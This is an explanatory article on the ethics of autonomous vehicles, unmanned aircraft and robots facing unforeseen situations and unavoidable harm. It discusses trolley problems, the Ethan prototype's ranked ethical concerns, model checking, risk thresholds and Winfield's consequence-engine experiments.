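# Ethical principles for autonomous systems in unforeseen situations and unavoidable failures

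## What it means for a machine's rules to run out

An autonomous system is a machine that selects its own actions without continuous human direction. Driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and some care robots are examples. These machines usually follow rules that people set beforehand, such as traffic law, the aviation code or the maker's operating limits. The ethics of unforeseen situations and unavoidable failures covers cases where a machine can no longer use those rules to decide what to do. A moving car or aircraft will still do something in such a case, so its makers have to decide which principles should govern its actions.

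In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe three cases derived from talks with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, an unmanned aircraft is lining up on a runway for take-off when its brakes fail. An aircraft with people on board is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the manoeuvring area to the right. The unmanned aircraft can go left, go right or carry straight on. Its ready-made plans for lining up all assume that the vehicle is in working order, so none of them applies once the brakes fail.

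### Four ways for rules to fail

On the runway, general prohibitions such as "do not hit people" still apply, but the aircraft has no rule specific enough to pick out an action. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, traces this kind of gap to designers having to decide in advance which rules to write down and which to leave out. A system that runs on those rules alone will cope badly with whatever its designers didn't anticipate.

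A rule can also fail when it does apply and the machine follows it. In another case from Dennis and colleagues, an unmanned aircraft meets an intruder head on in civil airspace. Under the Rules of the Air, aviation's counterpart to the highway code, it should turn right. It does, but the intruder, whose pilot may be malicious or just badly trained, keeps coming toward it. All the aircraft's stored plans obey the Rules of the Air, so they all amount to turning right again. The rule is clear, but it fails here because it assumes the other pilot will behave in a way that this pilot doesn't.

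Rules can also conflict. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car that drives briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Sources disagree about which rule should give way. Fisher and colleagues report that German law at the time did not let drivers break the speed limit even in life-threatening situations, on the argument that nobody should endanger one person to save another. Dennis and colleagues, however, assume that a good pilot will disregard the Rules of the Air to preserve life. Conflicts also cause technical problems. Nallur reports that the first researchers to constrain a machine with formal logic found its behaviour hard to guarantee once rules and situations contained even simple contradictions.

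Sometimes every remaining option causes or risks harm. This is called unavoidable harm. The third aircraft in the set from Dennis and colleagues is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. It can land in a field with overhead power lines, in a field with people in it, or on an empty public road. Each landing threatens people or important infrastructure and breaks the rule against flying below 500 feet.

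A single emergency can pass through several of these situations in seconds. The brakes fail on the runway and no plan applies, then a route planner supplies three new routes, each of which endangers something. The distinctions still matter because software has to detect a problem before it can respond. The prototype that Dennis and colleagues built begins to reason about ethics only when it has no plan left or when a plan it has tried doesn't seem to be working. Otherwise it treats its stored plans as ethical, on the assumption that its designers have checked them against the Rules of the Air. It can therefore miss a conflict between rules. If a lawful plan is available and achieves its goal, the software won't check whether a small breach of the law would have prevented an injury.

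### Outside trouble and faults in the system

The intruder aircraft and the failed brakes also differ in where the problem originates. The intruder is an outside threat to an aircraft in full working order, while the brake failure is a fault in the system itself. Regulators make a roughly similar distinction for cars in the UN guidance listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, which separates performance in nominal, critical and failure situations.

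A fault removes some of a machine's means of responding just when it needs them, and can also corrupt the information it acts on. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, used mathematical checking to show that their software executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs", where beliefs are the data it holds about itself and its surroundings. If a sensor fails and makes those beliefs false, the software may choose a terrible plan and still meet this standard.

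The two kinds of trouble can look alike to a bystander. One car might break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit in memory, and another because speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. Fisher and colleagues therefore want certifiers to consider what a system did and, at least sometimes, why.

For road vehicles, an automated driving system is the hardware and software that together drive in place of a person. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) for which its makers designed it. In a regulatory text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, this domain separates automated driving from driver assistance. A driver must keep supervising an assistance system, while an automated driving system can manage all the situations "reasonably expected" within its domain with no further input from the driver. When the system can no longer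 carry on with its normal task, it resorts to a fallback, often seeking a stable stop that engineers call a minimal risk condition. In *highly automated vehicle* (2023), the British standards body BSI defines a vehicle that needs no human to step in as the fallback.

Even inside the domain, on a dry street in daylight, a car's brakes can fail or a person can wander into the road. What counts as reasonably expected therefore matters a great deal.

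For a long time, the practical answer was to hand such situations to a person. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody designed or expected self-driving cars to make moral decisions, and that responsibility passed to the human when the car failed or met a dilemma. That answer requires a human at the controls, but in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and accompanying amendments extend older vehicle regulations to cars without traditional driver controls. The new UN Regulation is not yet binding. Under a notice issued by the United Nations (2026) on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

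### Machine ethics and the choice made in advance

Machine ethics is the field of artificial intelligence research that tries to make autonomous systems uphold the ethical, legal and social norms around them. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, explain its recent emergence largely by where machines have operated. Industrial robots have long been able to hurt people badly, but they worked in areas that only trained staff could enter. Machines that shared space with the public, such as automated pool cleaners, were too weak to do harm, whereas driverless cars share that space and can hurt people.

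Dennis and Slavkovik also adopt the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicitly ethical machines, whose designers settle the moral questions during development, and explicitly ethical machines, which make moral judgements themselves when they select an action. They consider implicit ethics clearly better where it is feasible, since inspectors can then evaluate the machine's moral choices while engineers are still building it. They see no alternative to explicit ethics when the surroundings are too complex or unpredictable for the implicit kind. The runway prototype is implicitly ethical until its plans run out and explicitly ethical from then on.

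None of this makes the machine a moral agent in the way a person is. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) regard the debate over whether machines can be moral agents as far from settled, and they attribute a machine's motivation to behave well to its designers, users and regulators. They also mention a puzzle called "Cake or Death", in which a machine is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. A person can answer that without a theory, but a machine has no common sense to draw on unless somebody has supplied it.

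In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids argue that no self-driving car can be completely safe, so somebody has to program how it will respond when a collision is likely or unavoidable. A driver who swerves half a second before a crash is reacting, and most of us judge a reaction leniently. The person programming the car works months ahead, with colleagues to consult and time to think, and so cannot use panic as an excuse.

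In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) recounts an early version of the problem, which the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined in 1996. An ambulance could be programmed either to always get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if that means crashing into pedestrians, or never to do so. The case raises the question of whether anyone could justify the first program. Whoever installs it adopts a policy knowing in advance that the ambulance may hit pedestrians, whereas a human driver who hits one has to answer for a single bad moment.

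Designers are also at a disadvantage because they don't know who will be on the road or how wet it will be, whereas the driver at least sees the actual people. The more a system learns from data, the less anyone has chosen a particular response. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) considers a brake failure in a vehicle controlled by a learned system. The system's choice emerges from statistical associations in data, and chance variation alone may produce different choices in emergencies that look identical. The people who train and test such a system still decide in advance, but less directly. Charisi and colleagues consider deciding in advance an advantage for systems that reason from explicit rules, because people can debate the principle and verify the program before anyone relies on it.

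### Three ethical theories and the trolley problem

Philosophers don't agree on a principle for a machine to follow when its rules run out. Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Under utilitarianism, the best-known form of this view, the right action is the one whose good and bad results add up to the best total.

Deontology judges an action by duties, which can forbid it even when it would lead to a better overall outcome. One test in Immanuel Kant's version, as stated in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), is whether the reasons for an action remain consistent with the assumption that everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Lying for convenience fails this test because the lie would not serve its purpose if everyone lied for convenience. The test applies almost literally to a carmaker, since the same code may control every car in a fleet. W. D. Ross, a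 twentieth-century deontologist, doubted that any absolute theory was possible and instead proposed a list of duties, any of which a weightier duty can override. They include keeping faith, not injuring others and preventing harm.

Virtue ethics starts from character, so on the runway the question is what a conscientious pilot would do. Engineers have used it less. Charisi and colleagues find theories of character less useful here because such theories don't specifically address individual actions. Dennis and Slavkovik wonder how virtue could apply to an agent that can choose its own reward function, the measure of its success.

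On the runway, all three theories would probably send the aircraft left, where only property is at risk. They are more likely to disagree when there are people in every direction, and philosophers have studied such cases mainly through the trolley problem. Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) compares two choices. In one, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, a pilot whose plane is about to crash can steer towards a less inhabited area. To make the numbers match, Foot replaces the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. In both cases, one person would die instead of five. Yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most are appalled by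 the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees even though it would be wrong to aim at it. The driver would be delighted if the lone workman found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, whereas the judge needs his victim to die. Foot once found the arguments for this doctrine conclusive but came to prefer another account, in which people have a strict duty not to injure others and a weaker duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would injure one man to help others, which is much harder to defend.

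Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) challenged that account in *The Trolley Problem*. In her version, the driver faints after his brakes fail, and a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley away from five people and towards one workman. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. He must therefore leave the switch alone if killing one is worse than letting five die, yet Thomson thinks he may throw it. But a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. The trolley problem, as she defines it, is to explain why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not. A Kantian would answer that the surgeon uses his victim as a means, whereas the bystander's plan would work just as well if the workman weren't there. Thomson finds this too simple. If the side track looped back towards the five, the bystander would need the workman's body to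 stop the trolley, and she doubts that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

A vehicle with failed brakes seems more like the driver in the trolley problem than the bystander, since the vehicle itself will hit somebody. By Foot's reasoning, it should then do the least injury. Software also weakens the idea that going straight on is a way of not acting. The runway planner that Dennis and colleagues wrote lists continuing as one of three routes and assigns it a risk. Thomson had noticed something similar about her driver, who would kill the five by just sitting there.

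In the debate about cars, "the trolley problem" often means a single forced choice between victims. Nyholm uses the phrase for the philosophical question of why some people may kill the few to save the many and others may not. The two are easy to confuse, which makes the trolley driver's choice sound more contested than it was, because everyone Thomson asked agreed that he may turn the trolley. Cases about cars can add people neither Thomson nor Foot had to consider. In one from Dennis and Slavkovik, a car's brakes fail in a tunnel with road workers ahead, and the only alternative to hitting them is to ram the wall and possibly kill the passenger, who owns the car.

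## Ranking principles and choosing the least bad plan

Whatever designers decide about the car in the tunnel, they have to express it in a form software can use. One simple method is to list the outcomes the machine should avoid, rank them by how bad they are, and have the machine choose the least bad plan. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster used this method in Ethan, the prototype for unmanned aircraft behind the three aircraft cases. Ethan's rules are short enough to work through by hand, so it is fairly easy to see what a ranking can settle and where it goes wrong.

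### An agent with beliefs, goals and plans

Ethan is a programming language for belief-desire-intention agents. These programs make decisions using beliefs, which are stored statements such as "the brakes have failed"; desires, which are their long-term aims; and intentions, which are the aims they are currently pursuing. The terms are technical and don't imply that the programs have minds.

The programmer also supplies a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event it responds to), a guard (the conditions that must hold before the agent can use it) and a body (the steps to carry out). In the runway case, the guard on the normal route requires the belief that all is well, which the agent infers whenever it has no belief that the brakes have failed. A report of brake failure therefore rules out the normal route. But if the brake sensor fails without reporting anything, the aircraft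 will carry on lining up.

Because ethical reasoning starts only once the stored plans have run out or failed, Dennis and colleagues added a record of the plans the agent has tried. The agent may use each plan only once for a given goal. When none is left, it requests new ones from an external planner, specifying the goal and the ethical concerns that matter in the current situation. The planner returns several plans, each labelled with the concerns it puts at risk. The agent then ranks these plans itself, because Dennis and colleagues preferred to keep the ranking private rather than send it to the planner and let it choose. For each scenario, they wrote a stand-in for the planner that returned a fixed set of already labelled plans, instead of building a general planner.

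### What goes into the ranking

An ethical concern is a principle that a plan may respect or violate. Dennis and colleagues call a concern formal when it applies regardless of the situation. They list four for civilian flight: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage self and do not damage property. An ethical policy ranks concerns by how bad it is to violate them. In this case, harming people is the worst violation and damaging property is the least bad.

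Software can't apply "do not harm people" until somebody specifies what counts as harm in a given situation. Moving ten metres to the left could injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in flight. Programmers therefore turn the formal concerns into substantive concerns, which are concrete outcomes to avoid in a particular context. In Ethan, a context is a phase of flight such as taxiing or landing. Each entry in the working policy consists of a context, an outcome and a whole-number rank, with higher numbers for worse violations.

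The agent may violate any of these concerns if every alternative is worse. By contrast, Arkin's ethical governor, an earlier module for autonomous weapons, vetoes any strike that breaks its rules. A veto is of little use to an aircraft with failed brakes, because rejecting all three routes would leave it rolling straight ahead.

Logicians have studied a related idea, the contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises only when someone has failed in another duty. For example, drivers must not hit anyone, but a driver who does must stop and help. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds such obligations in EU law, including some where one organisation's failure creates a duty for another. Ethan's concerns are different because they all apply at the same time. An aircraft that cannot avoid damaging a road must still avoid hitting objects on the ground. Ethan's policies also contain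 no duties triggered by a violation, so they don't cover what the aircraft should do after it has hit someone.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) can handle both priorities and contrary-to-duty obligations by giving each rule a numerical weight and adding up the weights of the rules an action breaks. Hitting someone and driving off then always has a higher total than hitting someone and stopping, whatever positive weights the designers choose. When several rules are involved, though, the exact weights matter. If they are badly chosen, breaking enough runway lights could outweigh harming a person, which cannot happen under Ethan's ranking.

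### Comparing two plans

To compare two plans, Ethan starts at the highest rank and counts how many concerns of that rank each plan violates. The plan that violates fewer is more ethical. If the counts are equal, Ethan compares the plans at the next rank down. Plans with equal counts at every rank are equally ethical.

The definition printed by Dennis and colleagues contains a slip. Its first clause requires the worse plan to violate a concern that outranks every concern the same plan violates, which is impossible because that concern would have to outrank itself. The comparison should be with the concerns the better plan violates. When Dennis (2023) restates the order in words in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, the comparison is between the two plans' worst violations.

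That restatement differs from the corrected definition in one respect. Suppose one plan violates a concern of rank 4 and two of rank 1, while another violates a different concern of rank 4 and one of rank 3. The definition compares the plans rank by rank, so it prefers the first: they tie at rank 4, and only the second violates a concern of rank 3. Dennis's wording favors the second plan because it has fewer violations in total. The difference does not affect any of the three aircraft scenarios, but an engineer would have to decide which version to program.

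### The three emergencies

In each scenario the planner returns three plans:

| Emergency | Plan | Ranks of the concerns at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | 2, 1 |
| Brake failure | Turn right | 3, 1 |
| Brake failure | Continue straight on | 4 |
| Erratic intruder | Turn left | 2 |
| Erratic intruder | Emergency landing | 4, 3, 2 |
| Erratic intruder | Return to base | 4 |
| Low fuel | Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
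| Low fuel | Field with people | 5, 2 |
| Low fuel | Empty public road | 4, 2 |

On the runway, the violations are ranked from least to most serious: damage to the aircraft itself (1), a collision with airport hardware (2), a collision with people (3) and a collision with a manned aircraft (4). Going straight on has the most serious single violation, and turning right has the next most serious. The aircraft therefore turns left, risking damage to itself and some runway lights.

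The program listing for this scenario reverses the numbers, giving 4 to the aircraft's own safety and 1 to a collision with the manned aircraft. Under the definition, those ranks would make the aircraft fly straight into the manned one. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the listing for the intruder scenario numbers its concerns in the same direction as the text, and Dennis's later slides also have the aircraft turning left. Still, the reversed ranking is valid, so the program would follow it.

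The runway ranks also put the lights above the aircraft, although the formal policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property. The working policy should refine the formal one, but here it contradicts it. The result doesn't change because turning left puts both the lights and the aircraft at risk.

In the intruder scenario, breaking the turn-right rule and breaking the 500-foot rule both have rank 2, hitting something on the ground has rank 3, and hitting another aircraft has rank 4. The lawful right turn has already failed. Turning left is the least bad of the new plans, so the agent tries it, but the intruder matches the turn. The two remaining plans both risk a collision with an aircraft. The emergency landing also threatens objects on the ground and breaks the 500-foot rule, so the agent returns to base and escapes the intruder.

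The labels in this scenario are questionable because the planner labels the left turn only as a breach of the turn-right rule and omits a possible collision. When two aircraft meet head on, one pilot's left is the other's right, so if the intruder had belatedly obeyed the rule and turned right, a left turn would have put both aircraft on the same side. With a collision label added, the left turn would have violations of rank 4 and 2, and the agent would have returned to base first.

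In the low-fuel scenario, landing in the field with people is the worst plan because a collision with people has rank 5. The other two plans both risk damage to critical infrastructure, which has rank 4. Landing in the field with power lines also risks damage to objects on the ground, which has rank 3, but landing on the road does not. The agent therefore lands on the road without comparing the plans at lower ranks.

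### What the proof covers

Ethan was built on an existing agent language partly so that properties of its choices could be proved. Model checking does this by exploring every state the program can reach within a model of its surroundings and checking whether a logical property holds throughout, whereas testing runs the program on only a sample of inputs.

Dennis and colleagues applied it to the intruder scenario. In their model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, and each emergency plan could succeed or fail. They verified four properties, one for each concern. For example, if the agent believes its current plan risks hitting something on the ground, every untried plan risks hitting either something on the ground or an aircraft. If it believes its plan risks hitting an aircraft, every untried plan does too. Checking each property covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds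 on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory.

Together, the four properties show that whenever the agent violates a concern, each alternative violates something at least as bad. They don't cover the tie-break. After the left turn fails, an agent that chose the emergency landing over the return to base would satisfy all four, since returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. Dennis describes two other checks on the aircraft example. One used anonymous plans with every combination of violated concerns, and the aircraft always selected the least unethical plan. The other varied which plans were available while keeping the plans and their consequences fixed, and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a road only if it had no field to land in.

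These proofs guarantee how the program handles a ranking and a set of labels, but they don't show that the ranking is right. If the designers had ranked runway lights above people, the model checker could have proved that the aircraft would always protect the lights. The proofs also don't show that the planner attaches the right labels, since Dennis and colleagues wrote them by hand.

The proofs also assume that the designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap and each has its own concern at rank 2, the agent can't determine which concern is worse, because nobody has compared them. For unknown contexts, Dennis and colleagues suggest, as future work, that an aircraft could send its formal concerns to a separate program representing the new surroundings, which would send back the substantive ones. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical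 Agent Reasoning* presents a later system, Juno, that updates its ethical settings when a specified condition becomes true, but somebody still has to write the condition and the update. Although Ethan was built for unforeseen circumstances, it handles only unforeseen problems in foreseen phases of flight.

It is also unclear how well the method would scale. To run the proofs, Dennis and colleagues had to add beliefs to the agent that served no other purpose, which they considered undesirable because the additions could affect how the program behaves.

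### A one-in-a-million risk to a person

Ethan checks only whether a plan may violate a concern, not how badly or how probably. Suppose the aircraft on the runway can turn left and certainly destroy a hangar full of equipment, or turn right with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a worker. The planner labels the left turn with property damage and the right turn with a collision with people. Ethan chooses the left turn, and would do so even if it destroyed fifty hangars.

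Some people will accept that result, but the ranking can produce a worse one. Suppose turning left breaks some runway lights and has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the worker, while turning right leaves the lights alone but will almost certainly hit him. Both plans have the same label for people, so they tie at that rank, and Ethan breaks the tie by sparing the lights and turning right.

One moral requirement has lexical priority over another when no number of violations of the lesser one could outweigh a single violation of the greater. Many people find such priority plausible when outcomes are certain. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, discusses the principle that nobody may kill an innocent person to spare any number of other people mild headaches, and cites Thomson as calling it "obviously true". Yet most of us would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend,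 knowing there is a tiny chance of killing someone on the way.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argues that a strict ranking of principles can deal with risk in three ways, all of them bad. It can forbid any chance of violating the higher principle, which is implausibly demanding because almost every action carries some chance of violating almost any principle. It can apply the higher principle only when a violation is certain, which means the principle will hardly ever apply. Or it can set a threshold and permit risks below it when enough good would come of them.

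Ethan comes closest to forbidding any chance of hurting a person, but the outcome differs slightly because it must always pick a plan. If the planner labelled every plan that had any chance of hurting a person, nearly every plan would carry that label. The label would then no longer distinguish between plans in most comparisons, and Ethan would choose based on damage to things like runway lights and paintwork.

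The natural repair is for the planner to attach the label for people only when the chance of a collision exceeds a threshold, say one in a million. Huemer objects that two actions can each fall just below a threshold while the pair exceeds it, so that each is permissible but doing both is not. This is a practical problem for an operator who installs the same policy in thousands of aircraft. Smith also objects that the result can depend on how finely the planner divides up the outcomes. Suppose ten people are in a field and each has a one-in-two-million chance of being the person the aircraft hits. Counted separately, all ten risks are below the threshold, but the chance of hitting somebody is about one in 200,000, well above it.

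Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, instead of how improbable it is, and doesn't conclude that lexical priority is hopeless. Tiny risks also cause problems for methods that simply weigh outcomes by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that small chances of enormous stakes can dominate decisions under both consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

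A threshold in the planner would also move a moral decision out of the ethical policy, where people can inspect it, and into a component that the proofs don't cover. Dennis and Fisher, who worked on Ethan, acknowledge the general problem in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), writing that researchers don't yet understand how far ethical concerns need labels for the severity of the impact and the uncertainty of the outcome. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, including Dennis, 2025) counts Ethan's ranking among the approaches that assume actions have certain outcomes.

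### Checking a machine's ethics when people disagree

Even with perfect labels, someone has to supply the ranking. Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* what anyone could prove about a machine's ethics when many dilemmas have no agreed answer. A common response is to ask the people affected for their values, write those into the system and have the same people approve the result. The system would then be correct by construction, leaving nothing to verify.

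Dennis and Fisher reject this because of a smart home they had helped to program. The home ran on Juno and followed the doctrine of double effect, which in their version says that no bad consequence may be the means to a good one. Having the lights on had a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe had a value of +10. During a simulated fire one night, the residents needed the lights on to see their way out. The balance was +9, but the software ruled out the evacuation because a bad consequence (the lights being on) was a means to a good one (the escape).

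The numbers and causal links look sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved them. The researchers who built Juno couldn't agree on how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, rather than as a step towards the escape. That would get everyone out of the house. But it changes only the description of the situation, not the values, which suggests that people can approve a machine's values without having approved what it will do.

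Dennis and Fisher propose checking two kinds of property instead of looking for a single proof that a machine always does the right thing. One concerns whether the software applies its ethical theory correctly, usually by always choosing the least unethical option by that theory. In an earlier project with a robot that could step in when a person walked towards danger, they used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test code of ethics, despite the laws' known flaws. The model checker gave the robot's decision program two or three possible tasks with every combination of preferences between them. Whenever the program chose a task that broke the third law (a robot must protect itself), every alternative broke the first law, on protecting humans, or the second, on obeying them. This was a proof about the software and didn't show that robots should follow Asimov's laws.

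The other kind of check tests whether the designers chose the right rules, using scenarios where people agree. A smart home should always evacuate people in a fire, day or night. An aircraft low on fuel should use an empty field if there is one. Dennis also proposes checks for overriding safety concerns and legal limits. These checks seem more useful than the first kind when people disagree about ethics, because people who rank privacy and autonomy differently can still agree that the house should let people out. But somebody has to think of each scenario first, so the checks can't rule out a bad choice in a situation nobody imagined.

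A scenario can also show that a ranking is too coarse. When Dennis and Fisher retell the low-fuel case using only the four formal concerns, the field with power lines and the empty road both count as damage to property, so they rank equally. The road ranks higher only under the more detailed substantive concerns.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. Such a test can catch obvious mistakes, but it is least informative on dilemmas where ethicists disagree.

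### Formal ethics in 2025 and 2026

Recent work keeps Ethan's approach of stating ethical rules in a form a computer can check, but extends it to more kinds of rules and systems. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) reviews two examples. In 2025, Priya and Rao combined a logic of obligation and permission with a logic of time, and used automated theorem proving to check the fairness and explainability of systems that predict reoffending and loan outcomes. Ghosh and Smith (2026) classify a system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and apply model checking. They also consider changing surroundings and multiple agents, and use an unmanned aircraft as their case study.

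Drechsler and Plump's own proposal applies to AI more broadly. They want developers to write selected moral values as checkable properties and use them throughout an AI system's development, for instance by turning the results of the checks into training examples. Their demonstration program compares actions as Ethan does. It counts violations at each priority level, and the highest level where two actions differ decides between them. In one example, an attacker asks where a person is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100) and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks lying above telling the truth. It still records the lie as a violation, and it needs no separate rule that permits lying in such cases.

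Drechsler and Plump's program differs from Ethan in a few ways that matter in emergencies. If two actions tie at every level, it reports that its ethical rules don't decide between them. A person can then choose, or the developers can add a rule. An aircraft rolling down a runway has no time for either, so it would have to choose using a non-ethical goal, which Drechsler and Plump also allow. The framework could also cover rules about time, such as requiring help within two steps of detecting a threat to life.

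Designers can also mark a rule as hard, so that any action that breaks it ranks below any action that breaks no hard rule. In the example, the hard rule is non-discrimination. The rule holds as long as at least one option respects it. If every option breaks a hard rule, the printed code goes back to comparing ordinary priorities, so the hard rule may no longer protect anyone when harm is unavoidable.

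Drechsler and Plump's guarantees, like Ethan's, hold only relative to the chosen rules and the program's model of the world, which may be wrong. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* partly addresses this problem by distinguishing what an action actually violates from what it might violate given the agent's beliefs. When those beliefs leave a fact open, the logic scores the action by its worst case. This is cautious, but it brings back the difficulty with tiny risks. If an aircraft can't rule out a person behind the hangar, the worst case of turning towards the hangar includes hitting that person, however unlikely it is that anyone is there.

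## Choosing when outcomes are uncertain

An aircraft that reacts to a barely possible bystander as if someone were certainly there needs estimates of how much harm each action would do and how likely that harm is, which Ethan's labels don't include. Researchers have tried to provide these using modules that simulate actions in advance, a test of whether a choice could be defended afterwards, and rulebooks that score whole trajectories.

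### Checking an action before it happens

Arkin's ethical governor checks plans that the rest of the system has produced and vetoes unlawful strikes. His architecture also allows for a component that constrains plans and another that turns unethical actions into ethical ones. According to New Scientist, Arkin tested the system in simulated combat, where drones could hold their fire or try to limit casualties near a school or hospital. He considers warfare a fairly easy place to start because treaties already set out the rules. But Nallur points out that the architecture does not specify how the software should determine whether an act is permissible.

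In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used simulation to make that judgement. Their robot has a consequence engine, a simulator of the robot and its surroundings that runs alongside the ordinary controller. Suppose the robot and a person are both approaching a hole that only the robot can detect. The engine starts from their current positions and simulates each action the robot could take next and what the person would then do. It scores each result separately for the robot and the person, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

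| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine then passes on only the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it passes on the action with the lowest score for the person. Here that action is to move ahead and right, so that the robot collides with the person before the person reaches the hole. A governor that always forbade hitting people would have blocked the only action that helps.

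Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine so that they could prove properties of its behaviour. Their version filters the actions once for each type of actor, in order of priority. It keeps the actions with the lowest total score for humans and, of those, the ones with the lowest total for robots. The ordinary controller then chooses from what remains. The researchers used a model checker on four abstract actions, with every combination of outcomes, to prove that the engine selects an action that drops a human into the hole only if every alternative does the same.

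Dennis and colleagues add up the scores when several people are in danger, so that the robot harms as few as possible, but the totals can give odd results. Three low-speed collisions add up to 12 and one fall to only 10, so the engine would let one person fall into the hole to spare three others a low-speed collision.

### Two to save at once

Winfield, Blum and Liu tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. A second e-puck stood in for the person, and the hole was a marked area that only the first robot's software could register. The engine ran on a laptop and began a new round of simulations every half-second, with time to simulate about 30 actions, each 10 seconds ahead. With no stand-in present, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one stand-in was heading for the hole, the robot diverted it in every run by cutting across its path, then continued to its own goal.

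The team then added a second stand-in. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs. The robot saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It failed completely in 42 per cent of runs, although it had time to save at least one. Videos showed that it would start towards one stand-in, turn towards the other almost immediately, and reach neither in time, which Winfield calls dithering. Many of the successes were due to chance, because the robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other.

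Winfield's team deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly because Winfield thinks ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That seems right for deciding whom to save, but dithering is a fault whatever they decide, because saving neither is worse than saving either. A reader of the blog quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots break exact ties at random and then stick to their choice. Sticking to the choice matters as much as making it at random, because a robot that tossed a new coin every half-second would still dither. Ethan, which keeps to a plan until it seems to be failing, would probably have saved one.

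Another weakness is that the engine looks only one action ahead. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also simulated the two-person case on a grid of 25 squares. Nobody was in danger at first, so the robot moved to the safe square nearest its goal, in a far corner. This left the hole between the robot and one of the two people. That person fell in with a probability of about 72 per cent, and the other never fell in. The grid was much cruder than the real arena, so the figure is weak evidence about real robots. Still, the robot ended up where it couldn't help, even though the engine had followed its ethical rule at every step.

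Looking further ahead would take more computing, and even one step can take a lot. Dennis and Fisher describe a later version on Nao robots that simulates only a sample of the available actions. The e-puck version also takes almost no account of likelihood. It simulates each action once and gives it one set of scores, so an accident that would happen once in a thousand attempts will usually not show up.

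### Whether a choice could be defended afterwards

The usual way to include likelihood is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability and add up the results. The total is the action's expected value, or expected utility when the values measure how good the outcomes are. Hansson (2007) objects in *Hypothetical Retrospection* that this method, as risk analysts normally apply it, treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people as equivalent to killing one person for certain. It also ignores whether the people at risk agreed to the risk.

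He adds that the method looks much worse once an accident has happened. Companies seldom respond to a fatal accident by saying that it was an acceptable part of maximising total utility. They usually admit that they should have done more or blame somebody else. This point is weaker than the others, because a company has legal and commercial reasons not to say that a fatal accident was acceptable, even if that is true.

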